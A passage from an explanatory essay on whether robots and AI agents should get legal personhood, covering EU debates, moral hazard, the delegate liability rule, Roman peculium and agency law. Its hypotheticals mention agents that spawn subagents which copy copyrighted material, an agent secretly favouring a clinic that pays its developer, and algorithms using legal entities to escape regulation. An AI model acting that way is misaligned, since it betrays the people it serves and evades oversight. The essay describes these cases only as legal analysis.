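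Opponents of electronic personhood wrote that a robot given legal status on the natural person model would have human rights, such as dignity, pay and citizenship, and that this would conflict with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. This is plausible, but the Parliament had not proposed to treat robots as natural persons. Companies have legal personality without being entitled to citizenship or a salary, and Leibo and colleagues' whole proposal depends on being able to choose a different bundle of rights and duties for each purpose.

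The objection fits the 2016 draft much better, because that draft still included rights for electronic persons, which the Parliament later deleted. Nevejans reasonably asked at the time whether a farm robot could demand leave, or whether a care robot could demand a salary before looking after an elderly person.

Electronic persons might still gain some human rights, as companies have. The first protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights protects the possessions of legal as well as natural persons. An electronic person with a fund might claim the same protection, and courts might later extend it. A legislature can decide which rights to grant at the start, but it has less control over how judges interpret them.

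The signatories argued that the company model fails because humans represent and direct a company, whereas a robot has no such humans behind it. Nevejans had argued more fully in her study that if a human does stand behind the robot, the electronic person is an elaborate fiction that achieves nothing. If no human does, the law would be treating "a mere machine" as an actor in its own right, which she found inconceivable. Delvaux told Delcker that a robot would remain a machine with a human backing it.

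The first half of this dilemma would also count against companies, whose separate assets are useful even though humans stand behind them. Nevejans needed to show that giving a robot separate assets would not be useful, or that insurance would work better.

The other half has been challenged as a description of the law. Bayern argues that an algorithm could control an American company with no human members, which would give a machine the role she thought impossible. In June 2026, the law firm Trowers & Hamlins discussed legislation in Argentina on "non-human corporations" and noted the questions it raises about sanctions and accountability. Her point still holds up well as advice to lawmakers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that responsibility for a company's actions ultimately leads back to identifiable humans, and that personhood matters mostly because the law can enforce consequences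 when somebody breaks an obligation. It also cites the American law professor Lynn LoPucki, who warned in 2018 that algorithms could use legal entities to escape effective regulation. Brensing notes that LoPucki wanted the law changed to prevent this.

The signatories' argument about trusts is their least developed. They said that trusts are extremely complex, would not solve the question of liability, and would still need a human trustee in the last resort. They were thinking of a human managing assets for a robot, whereas Solum had imagined a program managing assets for humans. A human trustee would also fill the human role they found missing from the company model. But trusts help their case in a way they did not mention. In English law a trust is not a person, and the trustee owns the property and must use it for the beneficiaries. A trustee could therefore hold a compensation fund for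 a robot's victims without the robot becoming a person.

### Delvaux's reply

Delvaux answered the letter in a press release on 13 April 2018, saying that the Parliament had never intended to give robots human rights and had only asked the Commission to study the implications of a legal status. Hansens reported in *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights* that she complained the experts had read only part of the text, and that this surprised her because some of them had contributed to the work behind it. She preferred the risk-based approach in paragraph 53, which would make the person best placed to prevent a risk liable for it.

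The resolution supports her on both points, though her first draft had contributed to some of the misunderstanding. She told Delcker that she was not sure electronic personhood was a good idea and that she had mainly wanted to start a public debate.

A few days later, in Leaders League's *Mady Delvaux-Stehres (European Parliament)* (2018), Delvaux-Stehres credited the proposal to several experts, including Andrea Bertolini, a law professor in Pisa, and Alain Bensoussan, a technology lawyer in Paris. They had wanted a way to compensate victims when a robot's autonomy meant that nobody else was liable. She attributed part of the criticism to a misunderstanding of the legal concept. But she also reported an objection from consumer associations and experts, unrelated to human rights, that companies no longer accountable for their products might take bigger risks. She did not defend the status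 against this objection, and instead recommended the risk-based approach and compulsory insurance.

### Robots as tools

Some opponents objected in principle to making any machine responsible. In September 2010, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and another British research council brought together experts from technology, law, industry and the arts to draw up rules for people who design, sell and use robots. *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) republished the five resulting rules. One is that "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents", and another is that it should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot. The group described robots as tools that are never legally responsible for anything.

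Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who helped write the rules, later explained the group's reasoning in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016). According to her, the academics agreed that robots are charismatic and that many people are eager to see themselves in machines. They feared that companies and governments could take advantage of this by treating robots as responsible in place of humans.

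The group also asserted that a human will be to blame whenever a robot malfunctions and causes damage. This is not always true if blame means carelessness, and the Parliament's whole argument concerned cases where no one was careless. The group's practical suggestions were better. It proposed a register of who is responsible for each robot, like Britain's register for cars, and said that lawmakers might want to require insurance. Both ideas reappear in the Parliament's 2017 list, so someone who regards robots strictly as tools can still support much of paragraph 59.

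Opponents ruled out holding the robot itself liable but did not agree on how to divide responsibility among humans. Sanja Dogramadzi, a medical roboticist in Bristol who signed the open letter, said that the creators of AI are "solely responsible for its actions", in TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018). Boden and colleagues spread responsibility more widely, because users can make a robot do things its designers never foresaw, and an owner may have a duty to supervise the user.

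COMECE, which represents the Catholic bishops' conferences of the EU, argued on more philosophical grounds that responsibility requires a capacity for freedom, that freedom is more than autonomy, and that a robot therefore cannot be responsible. It also feared that legal personality in one area might lead to a full range of rights and duties in others. The argument about freedom is a good reason not to blame or punish a robot, but it is less convincing against a mere duty to pay compensation, since strict liability does not require that anyone chose badly. COMECE thought that existing rules, which make humans ultimately liable, already offered workable solutions.

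### Moral hazard

The economic objection is that a legal person that absorbs liability can create moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. This objection applies regardless of what robots are or how clever they become. "By adopting legal personhood, we are going to erase the responsibility of manufacturers," Nevejans told Delcker, and Sharkey called the proposal "a slimy way of manufacturers getting out of their responsibility".

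The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, also opposed electronic personhood. Its members had conflicting views on legal personality when they debated AI on 31 May 2017, according to Robohub's *Livestream* (2017). The EESC's *Artificial Intelligence* reported that Catelijne Muller, who wrote the committee's opinion, called for a "human-in-command approach" in which machines remain machines. In a position paper of January 2019 based on its adopted opinions, the EESC rejected any form of legal personality for robots or AI. It argued that such a status would "hollow out" the preventive effect of liability law, create moral hazard in both development and use, and open the way to abuse.

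For example, suppose a robot has a 1% chance each year of destroying property worth €2 million, an expected loss of €20,000 a year. If a precaution costing €5,000 a year would remove the risk, an owner liable for the whole loss will buy it, since it saves €15,000 a year on average.

Now suppose only the robot is liable, as an electronic person with €100,000 of its own, so the owner can lose no more than that. The owner's expected loss falls to €1,000, and the precaution is no longer worth buying. The robot remains dangerous, and its potential victims bear the other €19,000 of expected loss. The owner would have a reason to buy the precaution only if the robot held more than €500,000.

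Insurance can restore the incentive, but the details matter. The table leaves out the insurer's costs and profit.

| Arrangement | Owner's expected yearly cost without the precaution | Saving from the precaution | Does the owner buy it for €5,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner is fully liable | €20,000 | €20,000 | Yes |
| Only the entity is liable, with €100,000 | €1,000 | €1,000 | No |
| Full compulsory insurance, with a premium that reflects the risk | €20,000 | €20,000 | Yes |
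| Insurance capped at €300,000, plus the entity's €100,000 | €4,000 | €4,000 | No |
| Full compulsory insurance at a flat premium | €20,000 | Nothing | No |

With full insurance, the victim receives the whole €2 million, and the owner takes care because the insurer charges less for a safer robot. This incentive works only if the insurer can check whether the owner has taken the precaution. If it cannot, it has to charge everyone the same, so the victim is still paid but the accident is no less likely. A general compensation fund financed by a one-off fee, one of the Parliament's options, would have the same weakness.

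The moral hazard argument works against an electronic person with little money and no insurance, but not against one that is fully insured at a premium that reflects its risk. The Parliament had listed compulsory insurance alongside electronic personhood, without saying whether the two would go together. Even if they did, it would be the insurance that removed the moral hazard, and an owner could buy that insurance without the robot becoming a person.

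Bryson returned to the subject in 2017 with two lawyers, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant. Unlike the signatories of the open letter, they accepted that a legislature can grant some rights and duties without the rest. They thought the legislature should ask what each right or duty would do for people the law already protects, and they feared that humans would use robots to shield themselves from liability.

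Bryson, Diamantis and Grant's main precedent was the International Tin Council, a body through which a group of states tried to control the tin market. The Council borrowed heavily and could not repay its debts when the price of tin collapsed. Its creditors sued the member states, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found no rule that made the states responsible for the debts. Courts can sometimes "pierce the veil" of a company and make its owners pay, but they do so rarely, and with a new kind of legal person they may have no precedent to rely on. A legislature could avoid this problem by writing the owners' liability into the statute. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant also considered a robot with no human directing it. Once such a robot had spent its money, its victims would have no remedy, because a court would have nobody else to hold liable.

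### Many entities, one model

Defenders of the status can reply that the law already tolerates these problems in ordinary companies. A delivery company with €100,000 and no insurance has the same poor incentives as an electronic person with €100,000. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank explains in *Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) why AI entities could be worse than ordinary companies. Solum, who wrote an article on AI trustees in 1992, published the paper's abstract with a strong recommendation in *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026).

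Zucca treats AI personhood as a grant of limited liability and asks when owners and developers would still take enough care. His first concern is that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split one business among many of them. Suppose a firm has €2 million in total and runs 20 agents, each with a 1% yearly chance of causing €2 million of damage. The victim of a single accident would recover the full amount if the firm kept everything in one company, but only 5% if it put each agent in a separate entity with €100,000, even though every entity would meet a €100,000 capital requirement. Zucca finds that grouping a few agents in each entity still preserves most of the owner's protection. In this example, five entities with four agents each would leave 80% of the loss unpaid.

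Ordering the firm to keep all its agents in one company would not solve the next problem he raises, that many entities run on the same underlying model. If accidents happen independently, at least one occurs in about 18% of years, two in the same year are rare, and the firm's €2 million covers roughly 91% of expected losses. If a defect in the shared model has a 1% chance each year of making all 20 agents fail at once, the average yearly loss is still €400,000, but it comes from a single disaster costing €40 million, of which the firm can pay only 5%.

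The firm using the agents can do little about such a defect. The model's developer can, but Zucca calculates that it bears only a small fraction of the harm under current liability rules. He compares this to securitisation, in which a lender packages loans and sells investors the right to the repayments. The developer is like the lender, and the victims are like investors who cannot price what they hold. Securitisation rules require the seller to keep at least 5% of the risk. Zucca argues that for developers to take efficient care, they would have to bear nearly all of the loss that deployers cannot pay, and the full harm from their defects if nobody can observe their safety work.

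Capital requirements may not help much either. Insurance regulation uses a 99.5% standard, meaning that an insurer should hold enough capital to survive all but the worst one year in 200. A shared failure with a 0.4% yearly chance could fall outside that standard. A developer that cut the chance to 0.1% might then have to hold just as much capital as before, and so get no reward for its safety work.

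These results assume that owners and developers respond mainly to the money they stand to lose. Reputation, regulators and customers also push firms to take care, and a large client can refuse to deal with an entity that has no assets. The problem is most serious for bystanders, who never chose to deal with the agent and had no chance to refuse.

Zucca thinks limited liability for AI entities can work if the law adds up liability across all entities under common control, makes developers liable for defects in their models and requires them to hold capital to cover that liability, and judges capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by solvency. Not all recent proposals meet these demanding conditions. *How to Count AIs* (2026), for instance, proposes "A-corps", companies with unique identifiers that would be legally responsible for everything an AI system does in their name.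 This would make it easier to find the defendant. But the paper also favours limited liability for the owners, "absent countervailing evidence", because ordinary companies have it. Zucca's analysis gives a reason to treat A-corps differently from ordinary companies.

### Refraining for now

In his 2026 study *From Slaves to Synths?*, Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, found little doubt that states have the power to create AI persons. He thinks most legal systems could do so but none has to, and he advises all of them to refrain at present. He argues that machines do not need legal personality to take part in commerce, because existing law already recognises contracts that software concludes for its users. He adds that if a driverless car were its own legal person, its manufacturer could tell victims to claim from the car, a claim that would be "an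 empty formality" if the car owned nothing.

Instead of personhood, he recommends traceable code, strict duties of oversight and mandatory financial security for potential harm. He would even accept corporate structures for AI systems if they proved necessary, as long as any limit on liability was transparent and subject to the usual rules for companies. This position is fairly close to that of the more careful supporters of a limited status. His advice also depends on lawmakers adopting the alternatives. If a legislature rejects electronic persons and does nothing else, victims of unforeseeable accidents still face the problem the Parliament identified in 2017, because they must show that a human was careless when it may be that no one was.

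## The case for treating AI systems as delegates

Vicarious liability can make an employer pay for an employee's careless mistake even when no manager was careless. A third position in the personhood dispute extends this idea to AI systems by treating them as delegates. A court can ask whether the system itself performed badly, but the person or firm that gave it the job pays for the harm. The victim can therefore be compensated without proving that a human was careless, and without the system having any money of its own.

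*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, is the fullest official statement of this position. The European Commission had asked the group in May 2018 to advise on liability rules. The experts were independent, and their conclusions did not bind the Commission.

### Why the experts saw no need for a new person

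In finding 8, the experts concluded that autonomous systems do not need legal personality for liability purposes. They reasoned that harm caused by even a fully autonomous system generally comes from a risk that the law can assign to an existing person or company. Where it cannot, they preferred new laws directed at individuals over creating a new category of legal person.

The experts accepted that a legislature could create a legal person with obligations and no rights. But like Kurki, they pointed out that such a person would need assets to compensate anyone. Letting it acquire its own assets would raise further questions about its legal capacity and how it enters into transactions.

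The experts illustrated the problem with a driverless car that is liable in place of its operator. Someone would have to insure the car or give it assets, but it is not obvious who. If the assets were too small, victims would try to sue whoever benefits from the car, which the experts called "piercing the electronic veil". If the assets were large enough to pay what victims can already claim, making the car a legal person would be "a mere formality".

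This is a good argument for finding 8, which is only that personality is unnecessary. It does not rule out that personality could sometimes be convenient, for instance to protect a compensation fund from the operator's creditors. The experts wrote that there was "currently" no need for it, and they took no position on company law, such as whether an AI system could sit on a board.

### Machines in place of human helpers

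Under the delegate rule in Finding 18, a firm that uses autonomous technology as it would use a human helper should be liable for the technology to the same extent as for the helper. The experts called this functional equivalence. Without such a rule, a firm could reduce its liability by replacing its staff with software that made the same mistakes.

The rule matters more for software than for robots. The experts also recommended strict liability for the operator, meaning whoever controls the risk of running a system and benefits from its operation, but mainly for machines that move through public places, such as vehicles, drones and delivery robots. The operator of an AI agent on a server would not normally be strictly liable, so people harmed by the agent would depend more on other rules, including this one.

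Suppose a hospital replaces the clerk who schedules scans with an AI agent. The agent reads referral letters, ranks patients by urgency and books their appointments. One letter describes a suspected spinal infection in unusual wording. The agent treats it as routine and books the scan for five weeks later, and the patient loses the use of a leg because of the delay. The hospital had chosen a well-tested product, monitored it and kept it up to date, and the developer had no reason to expect the error.

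The patient would probably lose a claim that depended on human carelessness. Under the delegate rule, the court instead treats the mistake as if a clerk had made it. A competent clerk would have noticed that the letter was urgent or asked a doctor, so the agent performed badly. The hospital is liable if it would have been liable for the clerk's mistake.

That last condition matters because European countries have very different rules on liability for helpers. The table takes the rules described by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies and applies them to the hospital, assuming the patient sues outside any contract.

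| National rule for human helpers | Does the careful hospital pay for the agent's mistake? |
|---|---|
| Some countries: the principal is liable if the helper acted under its direction and for its benefit | Yes |
| Germany: the principal can excuse itself by showing due care in choosing, equipping and supervising the helper | No |
| Austria: the principal is liable if the helper was unfit for the task or the principal knew the helper was dangerous | Only if the agent was unfit for the task |
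| Poland: the principal is strictly liable for a subordinate's culpable conduct, but not for an independent helper whom it chose carefully or who is a professional | Yes if the agent counts as a subordinate, no if it counts as an independent helper |

So in some countries, equal treatment would leave the patient without compensation when nobody was careless, which is the case that worried the Parliament. The experts seem to have overlooked this in one of their examples, where a surgical robot malfunctions unforeseeably in a hospital that has met every duty of care. They wrote that the hospital should be liable "in any case". But a German hospital could excuse itself if a human helper had made the mistake, so under finding 18 it could also excuse itself for the robot. Patients may have a better claim under their contract with the hospital, but bystanders have no such contract.

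The Polish rule also raises the question of what kind of helper an AI agent resembles. A hospital that rents its scheduler from a software company could say that it hired an outside professional. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on American-style tort law, proposes to decide this by how people and the system interact. If someone uses the system purely as a tool, the ordinary rules on defective products and warnings apply. If the two plan together, courts would use the test for independent contractors, which depends on control. The paper treats "autonomous drift" as a separate category. An agent that a hospital directs every day looks more like a subordinate than a contractor, but the expert group did not say how courts should decide.

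### Judging a machine's performance

Many countries make a principal liable only if the helper misbehaved, so a court needs a standard for judging a machine's behavior. Finding 19 compares the machine with a human until machines do better than people, and then with similar technology that the operator could be expected to use. The finding sounds firmer than the discussion behind it, in which the experts said they had not reached a final conclusion and offered this as the most convincing answer.

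They explained this with another example from surgery. If a robot makes a cut twice as long as a human surgeon would have made, it has clearly performed badly. If the cut is shorter than a surgeon's but longer than the best robots would have made, the question is whether the hospital should have bought a better robot. The experts would answer that in the same way as whether it should have bought a better X-ray machine.

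This largely goes back to treating the machine as equipment rather than as a delegate. Although the rule starts with how the machine behaved, liability ends up depending on whether the hospital chose it carefully, as it does under ordinary fault liability. The rule would still go further than fault liability when a hospital buys the best product available and that product malfunctions, because its performance then falls below the standard even though the choice was careful.

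The experts' example also involves a length that anyone can measure, whereas scheduling mistakes are harder to compare. Suppose that out of 10,000 urgent referrals a year, human clerks wrongly delay 50, the hospital's agent delays 20 and the best comparable product delays 5. The agent is better than the clerks overall, but it may still miss a letter that any clerk would have understood. A court that looks at that one mistake would find that the agent performed badly, but a court that looks at the error rate would find that it passed the human standard, and the patient would then have to show that the hospital should have used the better product.

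Even then, the better product would have prevented only 15 of the 20 delays, assuming its 5 mistakes would have been among the same 20. An individual patient could show a 75% chance that the better product would have avoided the harm, and whether that is enough depends on the country's standard of proof. The experts did not say whether courts should judge the single act or the overall rate. For victims, the single act is the better test while the technology is new, because a patient can prove what happened to one letter much more easily than the error rates of rival products.

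### Bertolini and Episcopo's criticism

Andrea Bertolini, one of the experts whom Delvaux had credited with the idea of electronic personhood, criticised the report with Francesca Episcopo, another private lawyer, in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They agreed that advanced machines are objects and that nothing about their nature calls for treating them as persons. But they thought it was a mistake to rule out personality in general, since it could still be a useful device for some applications, as it is for companies.

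Their version resembles the registered robot with its own fund, except that the firms that built and ran the machine would own shares in its legal entity. They would receive its income and bear its losses in proportion to their shares.

They had a good reason to want a single defendant. The expert group's proposals add an operator's liability to the manufacturer's without explaining how the two interact. After a driverless car crash, a victim might have claims against the manufacturer, a company providing navigation services, the owner and the "driver". Working out each party's share is expensive, and victims may sue the weakest party. A legal entity would simplify this, but so would a law that makes one firm liable to the victim and lets it recover from the others. Bertolini and Episcopo ultimately prefer strict liability for a clearly identified party who benefits from the technology and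 controls its risks.

Bertolini and Episcopo's other criticism is more damaging for AI agents. The experts had linked strict liability to movement, weight and public places, assuming that dangerous machines have bodies. Bertolini and Episcopo pointed out that trading software or a diagnostic program can also cause severe harm. The hospital's scheduler likewise injures a patient without physical contact.

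### Teubner's limited status

German-language scholars had developed a more ambitious version of the delegate idea. In *Teilrechtsfähigkeit for Autonomous Systems*, Schirmer (2019) used the German concept of partial legal capacity to propose a "halfway" status between object and person. Gunther Teubner, an emeritus professor of private law and legal sociology in Frankfurt, worked out what such a status could do. In a 2007 lecture, *Rights of Non-humans?*, he had described personifying non-humans as "a social reality today and a political necessity for the future".

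In *Digital Personhood?*, Teubner (2018) rejected full legal personality for software and proposed matching its legal status to its role. He would apply the basic status where a firm delegates decisions under uncertainty to software that pursues its own goals and behaves unpredictably. The software could then conclude contracts in the firm's name, as its representative. If the software caused harm, its own misbehaviour would count as the breach of duty, and the firm would be liable.

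Teubner calls this limited legal personhood. For a victim, the most important difference from the electronic person of 2017 is that the company pays. The result is much the same as under the expert group's rule, but the reasoning differs, mainly because Teubner thinks the law must recognise the software as capable of acting before it can treat the software's conduct as a breach. The experts compared the machine with a human helper, an approach that is easier for a court to adopt because it requires no new legal status.

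Teubner's scheme goes further when it is hard to isolate what the software did. If a doctor and the scheduling agent keep revising each other's rankings, he would treat them as a single human-machine association and judge their combined conduct. If the agents of ten hospitals trade appointments with one another and a patient's booking is lost, he would have the law define a risk pool that would be liable without anyone having to identify which agent caused the loss.

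These two ideas address real problems that the comparison with a human helper does not solve, but they would require much more legislation. A risk pool can compensate a patient only if somebody decides which firms belong to it and makes them pay in, and those firms would have many of the same incentives as contributors to any other common fund.

### The Roman peculium

Pagallo (2018), in *Apples, oranges, robots*, looks for a model for AI systems in Roman law, where enslaved people were property but carried on much of the trade. The head of a household could give a slave a peculium, a sum of money or property to manage. In Pagallo's view, this arrangement aimed to keep masters from being ruined by their slaves' decisions and to protect the people who did business with the slaves, and both aims would suit AI systems as well.

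Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, describe how much a Roman master owed his slave's creditors. The master owed the whole debt if the slave had acted on his direct orders. If the slave had been managing the peculium, a fund the master had entrusted to him, the master owed only up to its value. Under the same rules, a shop owner who gave an AI agent a budget of €5,000 would owe all of an €8,000 debt if the agent had been carrying out a specific order, but only €5,000 if it had been using its own discretion.

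Pagallo uses the example to separate legal persons from what he calls accountable agents, which can create rights and duties for others without being persons. As a modern case, he notes that the European Union acted in law for almost two decades before it had its own legal personality. He thinks opponents of electronic personhood confused the two categories and so rejected useful options along with the bad one.

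His main proposal for machines is a "digital peculium" for shared driverless cars, built into the design of the system. It would do what public funds for road accident victims do now. But the Roman cap suited people who had chosen to trade with the slave and could ask how much money backed the deal, while a pedestrian has no such choice. If a digital peculium limited what the car-sharing company owed, it would create the same moral hazard as an underfunded electronic person. It would be much safer as a guaranteed minimum, with the company liable for the rest.

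The Romans dealt with wrongs separately. Under noxal liability, which the expert group mentions as a precedent for the delegate rule, a master whose slave injured someone had to pay for the damage or hand over the slave. Handing over a copy of a scheduling program would not help an injured patient, so only the duty to pay is worth adopting.

Pagallo thinks the choice among such schemes is an empirical matter. He recommends testing them in special zones like those Japan has set up for robots, partly because insurers cannot set premiums without data on how often the machines fail. Testing in zones is sensible for cars, which can cause accidents only where they drive, but an AI agent that deals with strangers over the internet is harder to confine.

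### Kolt and the law of agency

Agency law is the part of the common law, the legal tradition of England and the United States, that governs people who act on behalf of others. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025), a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, uses it as an "analytic lens" to identify what can go wrong when people delegate work to AI. Kolt does not argue that courts should apply agency law directly to machines.

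Kolt's main example is a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which products the agent may sell, how it may market them or when it should check with the user. Human agents get vague instructions too, and agency law requires them to make reasonable inferences about what the principal wants and sometimes to ask. These rules could help a court judge a machine's performance. If the hospital tells its scheduler to keep the scanners fully booked, a reasonable agent would understand that urgent patients still come first.

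Other parts of agency law are harder to carry over:

- An agent must tell its principal what it knows, or should know, about matters that affect the job. Researchers cannot yet reliably establish what an AI system "knows".
- An agent must be loyal to its principal. An AI agent may have no interests of its own and still serve the company that built it, for example by using a customer's confidential information to train new models.
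- An agent can usually appoint a subagent only with the principal's consent or in an emergency. Some AI agents create others routinely, and it is unclear what those should report to the human at the top.

Kolt also doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents would work on AI agents. Pay and penalties may not change how a machine behaves, and people can't easily monitor one that works at great speed and scale. Kolt therefore wants developers to make agents loyal to society as well as to their users, and calls for more visibility into how agents operate and rules that divide liability among the people who design, operate and use them.

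Kolt quotes a serious objection from Chesterman's 2021 book, which argued that agency law stops being useful for liability just when AI becomes most autonomous. A principal is not liable for what an agent does beyond its actual or apparent authority, so a firm could defend itself against a claim by arguing that its agent exceeded that authority. The expert group avoided this particular problem by starting from liability for helpers, which depends more on how the helper behaved while doing the job than on what the principal had authorised.

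Most EU countries also belong to the civil law tradition, which has different rules. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of the field, notes that proposals based on agency law rely heavily on common law and omit other legal systems. Kolt's analysis is therefore more useful to European lawmakers as a list of problems than as a source of rules.

### Tracing human fault through the machine

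Mukherjee and Chang instead treat the machine's conduct as evidence about the people behind it. Their method, "operational agency", examines three features of a system: what it pursues, as a proxy for intent; how it predicts the effects of its actions, as a proxy for foresight; and its safeguards, as a proxy for the standard of care. A diagram then connects these features to the developers, the firms that adapted the system, the deployers and the users, so that a court can divide the blame among them.

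In one example, a user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user never asked for the copying, and nobody can sue the agents. A court applying the method could examine whether the developer had trained the agent to collect as much data as possible, whether the system could predict that it would copy protected material, and whether anyone had installed a safeguard against it. If the developer had left out an obvious safeguard, that would be the human fault the court was looking for.

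The method depends on good records. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies had recommended that manufacturers build in logging where appropriate and that courts presume the missing fact against a defendant who cannot produce the logs. Together, the method and these recommendations would help victims of hidden carelessness, but not the hospital's patient, because nobody in that case was careless.

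Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin of Yale Law School point out in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that many legal rules depend on intent, and warn that people who use machines that have no intentions might escape those rules. Gervais and Nay (2026) reply in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent has never been a simple report of someone's mental state. Courts have long inferred it from conduct or attributed it to companies, and they could do the same with conduct produced by an AI system. Gervais and Nay call the AI "the means of attribution, not its target," in a line quoted in a summary by the law firm Jones Walker.

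Jason Allen and Florian Gamper of Singapore Management University take a similar middle position, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026). They reject both legal personality for AI and the "simplistic view" that AI systems are mere tools. They argue that liability must always fall on a human or an existing legal person, but that the kind of liability should depend on how transparent, supervised and predictable the system is. Their proposed responses range from ordinary fault liability through strict liability to outright bans. This approach would give the hospital's patient a better chance of compensation than a uniform fault rule if the scheduler was opaque and unpredictable enough to justify strict liability.

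### An agent that cannot consent

Kolt quotes the definition of agency in the Restatement, an influential summary of American law. Under that definition, both sides must agree to the relationship, and the agent takes on duties to the principal. The Restatement also states that a computer program cannot be an agent "at present" and is an instrument of the people who use it.

Adrian McCullagh of the University of Queensland makes this objection in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026). He argues that "AI agent" is a technological label, not an accurate legal description. Because AI systems lack legal personality, they cannot give legal assent, owe duties of loyalty, hold property or bear responsibility. On this view, Solum's AI trustee is impossible under current law.

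McCullagh is right about agency law as a whole, but the delegate position depends on only part of it. A firm can be liable to outsiders because it decided to use the machine, whether or not the machine agreed to anything. A Roman master could be liable for a slave's dealings without the slave's consent. The expert group likewise proposed reaching the same result as the rules on human helpers without claiming that a robot has an employment contract.

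The objection is stronger for the duties an agent owes its principal. If the scheduling agent secretly favours a clinic that pays its developer, the hospital cannot sue the agent for disloyalty. It has to sue the developer, under their contract or under a law that requires developers to build loyal systems. Anyone who calls an AI system a delegate therefore has to say which human or company owes the duties a human delegate would owe.

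McCullagh also notes that the delegate rule may not protect people harmed when a criminal hacks or manipulates an AI system. The developer or deployer is ordinarily liable only if its own conduct, such as poor security, contributed to the risk. If the system is compared to a human helper, the result depends on the kind of attack. If a forged referral letter tricks the scheduler into cancelling a scan, the scheduler resembles a gullible clerk, and the hospital could be liable if a competent clerk would have spotted the forgery. If a hacker takes complete control of the scheduler, the hacker resembles an impostor sitting at the clerk's desk, and an employer is not usually liable for an impostor whom it took reasonable care to keep out. McCullagh suggests that legislatures consider strict liability or compulsory insurance to protect these victims, neither of which would require treating the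 machine as an agent.

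## Whether Europe settled on treating AI as a tool

The EU institutions gradually abandoned electronic personhood between 2017 and 2020, through speeches, advisory reports and a second parliamentary resolution, none of which had the force of law. The institutions did not all take the same view of AI, and the Parliament's own 2020 text supports more than one, so the outcome was not a clear decision to treat AI as a tool. Such a decision would have rejected the delegate position along with the electronic person, because a court that treats AI as a tool has no reason to ask how the machine itself performed.

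### The Commission lets the idea lapse

Carlos Moedas, the research commissioner, answered for the Commission on 15 February 2017, the day before the vote. According to The Parliament Magazine, he told members that EU law already applied to robots and cited rules on machinery, product safety, medical devices, drones and data protection. Those rules mostly aim to prevent harm, so they do not settle who compensates a victim. Moedas acknowledged that digital technology made liability hard to determine, and said that the Commission was consulting on autonomous systems and evaluating the product liability directive. In the magazine's account, he took no position on electronic personhood. The Commission also sent a formal reply, which Parltrack lists as SP(2017)310.

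Kaja Kallas, an Estonian liberal who had written the industry committee's opinion, objected to both electronic personality and strict liability because she thought they would "shift all the responsibility onto robots or manufacturers" and make users passive. Nevejans opposed electronic personality for nearly the opposite reason, since she feared that manufacturers would escape responsibility. Opponents of electronic personality therefore disagreed about who should pay instead.

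The European Commission published its AI strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), on 25 April 2018, two weeks after the press reported the open letter. It defines AI as systems that analyse their environment and take actions, "with some degree of autonomy", to achieve specific goals. Such a system can consist entirely of software, whereas the Parliament's definition of a smart robot required a body. The Commission promised guidance on the existing product liability rules and a detailed analysis of emerging challenges. In *European Commission artificial intelligence plans postpone hard decisions to later* (2018), the European consumer organisation BEUC regretted the lack of a clear commitment to update the rules.

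Andrus Ansip, the Commission vice-president for the digital single market, was blunter at the launch. "I don't think it will happen," he said of legal personality, according to Science|Business' *EU to boost artificial intelligence research spend to €1.5B* (2018), and added that he did not think his vacuum cleaner needed human rights. Delvaux had explained less than two weeks earlier that the Parliament had never intended to give robots human rights. Ansip's remark was a prediction, and his joke did not address the narrower idea of a robot with its own compensation fund. Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* (2019), an academic blog post, suggests that the strategy could be seen as a "blocking wall" to further discussion in the EU, "at least for now". That seems a fair description of the politics, but the Commission could block discussion without deciding whether robots should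 have legal personality.

The firmest rejection came from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the Commission had appointed to advise on its strategy. The group's policy and investment recommendations of 26 June 2019 include "a clear statement against" legal personality for AI systems or robots, according to COMECE's *Will the EU face AI's ethical, legal and political challenges*. COMECE was not neutral, since it had opposed the status itself. The 2019 liability report, by a separate group of experts, only found personality unnecessary. The High-Level Expert Group made 33 recommendations, according to the European Commission, which was free to ignore any of them.

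The European Commission avoided adopting the liability experts' conclusions as its own. Dirk Staudenmayer, who headed the contract law unit in its justice department, stressed that their report was not the official line and that the Commission had no position yet, according to Eurosmart's *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. Agence Europe's *Experts suggest that Commission should limit itself to 'adjustments'* predicted in January 2020 that the Commission "may well turn a deaf ear" to the previous Parliament's request. In a report the following month, the Commission still called it essential to analyse whether the legal framework could protect users. Three years after the request, it had neither taken up electronic personhood nor chosen an alternative.

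### The Parliament's second resolution

A new Parliament, elected in 2019, returned to the subject on 20 October 2020. The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) asks the Commission to propose a regulation, a type of EU law that applies directly in every member state, and includes a full draft of one. Members adopted the text by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to the official summary. The majority was much larger than in 2017. But members voted on the whole text, which mentions legal personality in only two clauses, one in paragraph 7 and one in the draft's preamble, so the result does not show how many opposed electronic persons.

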